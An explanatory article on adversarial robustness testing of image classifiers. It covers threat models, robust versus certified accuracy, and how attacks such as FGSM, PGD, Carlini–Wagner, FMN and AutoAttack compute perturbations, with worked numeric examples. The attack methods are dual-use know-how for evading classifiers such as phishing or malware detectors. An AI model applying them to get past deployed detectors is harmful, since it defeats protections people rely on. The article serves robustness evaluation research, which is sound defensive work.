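# Testing neural networks with adversarial examples: choosing attacks, datasets and architectures, and comparing the results

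## What an adversarial test measures

An adversarial test measures how often a trained neural network still answers correctly after someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The tester takes inputs with known correct answers, runs an attack (a program that searches for a small change to each input that will cause a wrong answer) and counts the answers that stay correct. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and the altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person.

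The idea of adversarial inputs is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found ways to construct such inputs by gradient optimisation. Szegedy's group fooled deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

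One reason to run adversarial tests is security. Another is to find rare failures, which random testing usually misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing practice, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a deliberate search may do much better.

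### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier takes an input and picks one class from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers each) in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Models commonly take these photographs as inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

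The network turns x into one score per class, the logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The loss is a single number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write for an input of true class y as

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_y)),

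where z_i is the logit of class i and the sum runs over every class except y. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The loss is about 0.35. If a small change to the image moves the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and −1.0, the loss rises to about 0.96 and the answer becomes "dog".

An attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find small changes to an image that raise the loss. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts them to lower the loss, using the gradient with respect to the parameters.

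### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Carlini and colleagues give the standard definition. For an input x with true class y, a distance measure D and a limit ε, an altered input x' is an adversarial example if D(x, x') ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x'. Some definitions also require the model to classify x correctly, as in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). The difference δ = x' − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. x' must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1, a constraint that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) includes in its statement of the attacker's problem.

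The distance is usually a norm of δ, of which four are common. For an image of only four numbers and the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), they come out as follows:

- ℓ0 counts the numbers that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.07.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares: 0.05.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, and for ImageNet it is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps. The small perturbation above exceeds that limit because one of its entries is 0.04, but it is well within the other usual CIFAR-10 budget, 0.5 in ℓ2. Budgets in different norms allow different sets of changes, so their sizes can't be compared directly. For example, changing all 3,072 values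 of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the true class, which limits how large ε can sensibly be. Carlini and colleagues say that on CIFAR-10, noise of size 0.2 in ℓ∞ already makes most images unrecognisable, and misclassifying those images is not a flaw in the model.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants and knows, as well as what the attacker may change, which is set by a norm and a budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example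 that exceeds 1.5 in ℓ2 does not refute that claim, even if it stays small in ℓ∞, though it may be worth knowing about.

An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give one particular wrong answer. For example, a malware writer needs a targeted attack to make a detector label the program benign.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or nothing from it, as when the attacker builds the adversarial example on another model. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as tests against the worst case, although few real attackers have a company's parameters. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. They also adopt Kerckhoffs'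 principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

The weakest part of the standard threat model is its limit on how far an input may be changed, because real attackers have no reason to respect an ℓ∞ limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but keep them because the limits are exact enough to test against and because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost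 certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing the test does not imply that a model will withstand those more realistic changes.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, at a given budget, is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. An input that the model misclassifies before the attack counts as an error in both.

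An ordinary network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 for a standard CIFAR-10 network.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. At each step, an attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. This makes models much more robust but reduces their clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 such models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust of its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 reached 93.6% clean and 75.28%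 robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy. For 41 models on that track, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an ordinary network of the same architecture. The adversarially trained versions were 7.9 points less accurate on clean images on average.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model is robust at an image x if it outputs the label y for every image x' within ε of x. A single adversarial example disproves robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because a search tests almost none of the allowed images. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which allows roughly 10^3,780 different images. Exact methods can avoid checking every image individually, but the problem is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, and the running time of these methods can grow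 exponentially.

Some images that survive an attack have no adversarial example within the budget, while others have one that the attack missed. Missed examples can only raise the measured robust accuracy, so it is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack finds more of these examples and lowers the bound toward the true value.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between images. Doldo and colleagues measured this with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in repeated small steps. Against an undefended ImageNet model at 4/255, the median was three steps. Other images take thousands of steps before the model misclassifies them, and a tester who stopped after a hundred would have recorded those as robust. Doldo and colleagues also report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench obtains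 with a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. This is some reassurance about PGD, but both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

A published robust accuracy can fall when someone attacks the same model again, but a later attack that fails never raises it back. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is published with 99% robust accuracy and a later attack cuts that to 80%, everyone should cite 80% from then on.

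The bound strictly applies only to the images tested. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracies for four ImageNet models on a random sample of 1,000 validation images. At that sample size, a result near 60% has a sampling error of about three points either way, in addition to any error from adversarial examples the attack failed to find.

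Robust accuracy is also an average. It considers the worst case for each image but then weights all images equally, so it does not show how small a change would break the most fragile ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) created fragile cases deliberately. They gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a model adversarially, and then attacked the planted images whose wrong label the model had learned, aiming to restore the original label. At 8/255, this attack succeeded on 91.10% of them, while the comparison attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the model had classified correctly. Some of the difference must come from the mislabelling itself, since the attack pushes the model towards what the picture shows. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an average can hide fragile inputs than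 that any normally trained model contains many of them.

### Certification gives a lower bound

Certification bounds the same quantity from below by trying to prove that no failure exists, rather than searching for one. One simple method, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values that each pixel could take within the budget. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each of the network's internal values, ending with the logits. If the lower bound on the "cat" logit is 1.5 and no other logit has an upper bound above 1.2, no allowed change can alter the answer.

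If instead the range for "dog" reaches 1.8, the method returns no proof. The image may still be robust, because the ranges are generous and perhaps no single image produces the lowest cat score and the highest dog score together. A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. The share of test images with a correct classification and a proof, the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy. (Melis and colleagues state the relation for the loss, where the directions swap: an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certification an upper bound.)

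A hypothetical model tested on 1,000 images might have a clean accuracy of 80%, a robust accuracy of 60% under attack and a certified accuracy of 35%.

| Result for the image | Images | Status at this budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 200 | Not robust |
| Attack finds an adversarial example | 200 | Not robust |
| Attack fails, and so does the proof | 250 | Unknown |
| Proof succeeds | 350 | Robust |

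The true robust accuracy on these images is between 35% and 60%. A better attack would find adversarial examples for some of the 250 unknown images, and a tighter proof would show that some of the others are robust.

The two bounds can also be checked against each other. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, either the proof or its implementation contains a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports such a check with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard test of image classifiers. Accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy at every budget. Jung and Szyller point out that the two kinds of claim take different evidence to refute. One counterexample refutes a certificate, but not a reported robust accuracy of 60%, which already counts four images in ten as failures.

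Certification cannot replace attacks so far, because for most networks it takes a lot of compute and gives loose bounds. Adversarially trained models are generally hard to certify, and models trained for certification often have lower clean accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, does scale to ImageNet, but it certifies only the smoothed classifier, and only with a stated probability. A certificate also covers only the inputs that someone has checked. For most models, the available figure is the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks, and its value depends on how well the tester attacked.

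### The steps of a test

In order, a test runs like this:

1. State the threat model. A typical one for CIFAR-10 is an untargeted white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞.
2. Choose the models and the test images, and record clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release the exact model they tested, so that others can attack it again.
3. Choose an attack that suits the norm and the model, and set its options, such as the number of steps. Default settings are not enough for a new defence, because earlier researchers tuned them on earlier models.
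4. Check that the attack works. Doubling the number of steps should not turn up more adversarial examples, and a larger budget should never make the attack less successful.
5. Measure robust accuracy. With several attacks, an image counts as robust only if all of them failed on it. Many researchers also report the attack success rate, which may count a different set of images.
6. Compare the result with others obtained under the same threat model, on the same data and with attacks of similar strength. A model that reaches 60% in ℓ∞ and one that reaches 70% in ℓ0 have taken different tests.

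## How the main attacks compute a perturbation

Attacks on classifiers solve one of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack searches for a perturbation of size at most ε that causes an error, usually by maximising the loss. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

- Fixed budget: maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

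In both cases x + δ must be a valid image.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why the second problem is harder. The first problem limits only δ, so an attack that exceeds the limit can bring δ back within it by simple arithmetic, an operation called projection. In the second problem, the constraint is on the network's prediction, and there is no simple formula for finding the misclassified image nearest to a correctly classified one.

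One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each ε. Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds adversarial examples for three images at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Measured robust accuracy is then two thirds at ε = 0.015 and one third at ε = 0.03, and it can be calculated for any other ε from the same three distances. These figures are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

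### FGSM: one step

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Its formula is

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so FGSM adds ε to every colour value whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε from the others. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so FGSM can change every value by the full ε, however small its gradient entry. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass.

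Tiny changes to an image's pixel values can have a large combined effect because they all move the model's output in the same direction. For example, a linear score over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image might have weights that are all either 0.1 or −0.1. FGSM at ε = 8/255 shifts this score by 0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. If the attacker chose the signs of the changes at random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be under 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

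### A linear classifier worked by hand

Consider a classifier with three inputs, the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.05.

The model outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a cat and has a score of s = 0.7. This score is its margin, the amount s must fall to reach the decision boundary, where the output changes.

A perturbation δ changes the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the score falls most when δ = (−ε, +ε, −ε), by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The score must fall by 0.7 to reach the boundary, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that does this is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2.

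In ℓ2, the most efficient direction is directly opposite the weight vector, and the fall is ε times that vector's length, √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29. The smallest change that produces a fall of 0.7 is roughly (−0.27, 0.13, −0.07), which has length 0.7/2.29 ≈ 0.31 and changes the input with the largest weight most. In ℓ1, the best choice is to change only x₁, by 0.7/2 = 0.35.

Each distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack, and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 attack. Two of the attacks below use this rule to estimate the distance to the boundary.

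The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, +1, −1), the opposite of the weights' signs. FGSM with ε = 0.25 therefore moves the input to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), where the score is 0.7 − 3.5 × 0.25 = −0.175 and the answer is "dog". No other perturbation within this budget gives a lower score, because the weights are the same for every input and each value has already moved as far as it can in the direction that lowers the score. For a linear classifier, FGSM therefore shows whether any attack within a given budget can succeed. At ε = 0.15 it leaves a score of 0.175, so no attack can succeed at that budget.

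Unlike a linear model's gradient, a deep network's gradient changes between inputs. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, with different weights in each piece. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumed that the pieces are large enough for a linear attack to work well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an input and its FGSM example lie in different pieces, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than one in a random direction.

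FGSM can miss an adversarial example if the small classifier has one extra unit that adds 2 · max(0, x₂ − 0.6) to the score. The unit is inactive at the original input, so the gradient there is unchanged and FGSM again moves to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). At that point the unit adds 0.3, which brings the score to 0.125, and the classifier still answers "cat". The point (0.25, 0.6, 0.25) is also within the budget and is adversarial, with a score of −0.025. FGSM missed it because raising x₂ beyond 0.6 increases the score, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that change.

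### PGD: many steps, with random starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, for an ℓ∞ budget is

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x_k, y)) ).

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection. In ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the range from 0 to 1. In ℓ2, the usual version of the attack steps along the gradient itself and shortens δ to length ε if it is longer than that.

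With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, PGD finds the adversarial example that FGSM missed:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.025 |

At step 3 the extra unit is active and the gradient for x₂ has changed sign, so the next step lowers x₂ again. At step 6 the update would move x₁ and x₃ to 0.20, but the projection keeps them at 0.25.

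Taking several smaller steps instead of one can greatly increase an attack's success rate on real networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network at 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of 1,000 images, and ten smaller steps without a random start succeeded on 99.6%.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a tester can restart it from several such points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Different starts can give different results because the loss has many local maxima, and each run follows the gradient to whichever one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima lay far apart, with angles near 90° between them, but their loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers.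 The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy AutoAttack later lowered from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. It fails for models whose loss gives PGD little useful gradient. PGD also depends on its step size. In the small example, with a fixed step of 0.25, x₂ keeps alternating between 0.75 and 0.50, and the score never falls below 0.075.

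### Carlini–Wagner: distance plus a penalty

The best-known minimum-norm attack is the Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It drops the awkward constraint on the network's answer and adds a penalty for failure to the quantity that it minimises. In ℓ2, with a target class t, this quantity is

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ ).

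The penalty f measures how far the target's logit lies below the highest other logit. With κ = 0, the usual setting, f reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and the attack then minimizes only the distance, which shrinks the perturbation. With a positive κ, the attack continues to raise the target's logit until it exceeds the others by κ, which gives a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation. For an untargeted attack, f measures how far the true class's logit lies above the highest other logit.

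The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. The best value varies from image to image. Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST alone. The attack therefore uses binary search to choose c for each image. The comparison of penalties in the 2016 paper used 20 search rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

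The attack keeps the image valid without projection by writing each colour value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which may take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the colour value always lies between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each variable using past gradients and can work poorly when its variables are clipped after every step.

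*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used. Its gradient is tiny around an image that the network classifies with confidence, so the attack makes progress only if the penalty's weight, c, is huge. The gradient then grows very quickly, and with the same c the attack optimizes the penalty without keeping the distance small. A penalty based on a difference of logits changes much more evenly.

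The perturbations can be so small that rounding to whole brightness levels undoes some of them. When this happens, the attack repairs the rounded image by changing one brightness value at a time.

### DDN and FMN: a budget that adjusts itself

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack by Rony and colleagues, does not need c. It works like PGD in ℓ2, but its budget ε changes at every step. DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial and by 1 + γ if it is not. It then takes a step of set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. Near the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of steps multiplies it by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², which is slightly less than one, so ε gradually shrinks.

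On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took over 35 hours, and DDN's untargeted results were better.

DDN works only in ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. FMN uses the margin L = z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, which is negative when the model misclassifies the image. Each iteration updates ε, then δ.

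The update of ε depends on how the search is going:

- If the attack has found no adversarial example yet, it sets ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖∇L‖_q. The second term is the rule from the linear example: the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient.
- If it has found one before but the current image is not adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current image is adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ. If the smallest perturbation found so far is smaller still, ε takes that size.

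FMN updates δ by taking a step that lowers L, projecting the result onto the current budget, and clipping it so that the image stays valid. For the ℓ0 norm, the projection keeps the ε largest entries of δ by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The step size and γ shrink over the run to reduce oscillation around the boundary.

For the linear classifier, the first estimate of ε in ℓ∞ is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, which is exact. With the extra unit, the first estimate is still 0.2, but the true minimum is 0.24. The lowest score within 0.2 of the original input is 0.1, at (0.3, 0.6, 0.3), and the next estimate, computed from that point, is 0.2 + 0.1/3.5 ≈ 0.229.

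Another difference is that FMN only shortens perturbations that are too long, whereas DDN always rescales them to length exactly ε, which hinders the search in norms that favour changing few values. FMN also needs no initial guess for ε, and a later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit so that nothing restricts the first steps. Neither attack is certain to find the smallest perturbation, because both can settle at a point on the boundary that is closer to the input than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall.

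### AutoAttack, part one: APGD

A tester who uses PGD must choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the model look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, to take these choices away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, in one run of 100 iterations.
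2. APGD with the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, in nine runs of 100 iterations, each towards a different wrong class.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also in nine targeted runs of 100 iterations.
4. Square, a black-box attack, with 5,000 queries.

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size η and some momentum, which means that each step keeps part of the previous one. It first computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the last move:

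z = Π( x_k + η · g ),

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}) ).

In ℓ∞, g is the sign of the gradient, as in PGD.

The step size starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase is long and later decisions come more often. APGD halves η at a checkpoint if either of these holds:

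- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

For example, η stays the same at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, APGD continues from the best point it has found. Large steps at the start explore the allowed region, and small steps later refine the best result. The checkpoints move in proportion to the number of iterations. In the small example, where PGD with a step of 0.25 swung back and forth without success, three halvings would bring x₂ close enough to 0.6 to cause the error.

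Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy each time. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. However, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00%, only slightly below the 54.84% under the version of PGD that succeeded most often. Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted ratio loss made a bigger difference, lowering average robust accuracy under APGD to 48.53%.

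### The ratio loss

Cross-entropy fails when a network is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i,

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i. When p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and every term nearly vanishes. The cat photograph from the first section had the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck, which give the cat a probability of about 0.71. Multiply all the logits by 1,000, and the answer is the same for every image, but the probability of "dog" is now about e^−1000. A computer rounds this to zero, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The model is no more robust than before.

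The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) ),

where z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. For the cat, it is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = −1/3. With the logits multiplied by 1,000, it is −1,000/3,000, which is again −1/3. A common factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the gradient is also the same at any scale. A constant added to every logit cancels too, because the formula contains only differences.

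The loss is negative while the answer is right and positive once it is wrong. For the altered cat image, with logits 1.2, 1.6 and −1.0, it is 0.4/2.6, or about 0.15. The Carlini–Wagner logit difference also avoids vanishing probabilities, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the ratio loss:

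−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 ).

The denominator changes because, if the target t were the class with the third-highest logit, the original denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 however the attack changed the image. The new formula needs at least four classes.

The targeted version aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Any wrong answer still counts as success. This makes the search more varied than following whichever class is closest. The targeted version was stronger for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, by up to 12.48 percentage points. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

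### FAB: walking along the boundary

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) comes from Croce and Hein (2019), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each iteration, it treats the network as linear around the current point and estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class l as

|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q.

FAB uses a linear approximation of the classifier to estimate the distance to each class boundary, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. It picks the class with the nearest boundary and computes two points on that estimated boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two, moved slightly further so that it is more likely to cross the boundary. Including the point closest to the original keeps the perturbation small. DeepFool, an older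 attack, uses the same linear estimate but not this point, and usually ends up further from the original than necessary.

Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, following the decision boundary and finding smaller and smaller perturbations. A few extra evaluations at the end locate the crossing point more precisely. FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect it, because a common factor cancels in the distance formula, as it does in the ratio loss.

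The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB towards one target class at a time.

FAB is also useful for checking APGD's results because it works differently. On 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that AutoAttack tested at 8/255, the robust accuracies under FAB and targeted APGD were within one point of each other. On another model, robust accuracy was 58.13% under FAB and 0.53% under targeted APGD. FAB is also a poor choice for models with random components, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random change in the model can restore the right answer.

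### Square: a search without gradients

APGD and FAB both rely on gradients, so they can fail together when a model's gradients are useless. Square needs only the model's output scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) bases it on random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the result is better.

In ℓ∞, Square starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel (red, green and blue) by either +ε or −ε. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially sensitive to such patterns. Each iteration then does the following:

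1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to all the values in the square, and clip the result to the budget and to a valid image.
3. Run the model once. Keep the change if the margin of the true class has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

The change is 2ε because it moves a value from ε below its original to ε above it. Every value therefore stays at the edge of the budget, except those cut off by the limits of 0 and 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at this edge. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the area of the squares halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, for the same reason that APGD halves its step. The ℓ2 version moves part of the perturbation from one window of the image to another, so that the total length stays at ε.

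Square only compares the scores of two images, so a flat or misleading gradient doesn't affect it. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's test, which had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples, targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 32.34%, and Square lowered it to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. Where gradients are useful, Square is usually weaker. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, it left accuracy at 53.10%, compared with 44.28% for targeted APGD. On MNIST, however, Square was best or joint best on all nine models.

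### What the combination costs

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order and drops each image as soon as one succeeds. An image that none of them breaks takes about 200 queries for the first attack, 1,800 for the second, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square, or 9,700 in total. Square uses more than half of these queries but often breaks few additional images.

The average number of queries therefore depends on the model. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 model with 0% robust accuracy in ℓ2, and 7,566 on one with 77.1%.

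Croce and Hein modify the attacks for models with random components. APGD averages 20 gradients at each point and uses the untargeted losses, Square averages 20 outputs before accepting a change, and FAB is usually omitted.

### Choosing an attack

The threat model largely determines which attack to use. A fixed-budget attack at a given ε is suited to testing a claim about that budget, while a minimum-norm attack is suited to measuring robust accuracy at many budgets. The attack must also work in the norm that the claim uses. For example, DDN cannot test an ℓ∞ claim, and AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version.

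The tester's access to the model further limits which attacks can be used. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks such as Square, decision-based attacks that use only the predicted class, and transfer attacks. Transfer attacks use a surrogate model and often add momentum so that the examples work on other models.

White-box attacks differ most in the norm they use. AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, ranked APGD, DDN, σ-zero and PDPGD above the rest. σ-zero is an ℓ0 attack that replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation whose gradient it can follow. PDPGD works in all four norms. Like Carlini–Wagner, it weighs distance against misclassification, but it adjusts the weight as it runs, so it doesn't need a separate search for c. PDGD and ALMA also adjust the weight as they run, in slightly different ways.

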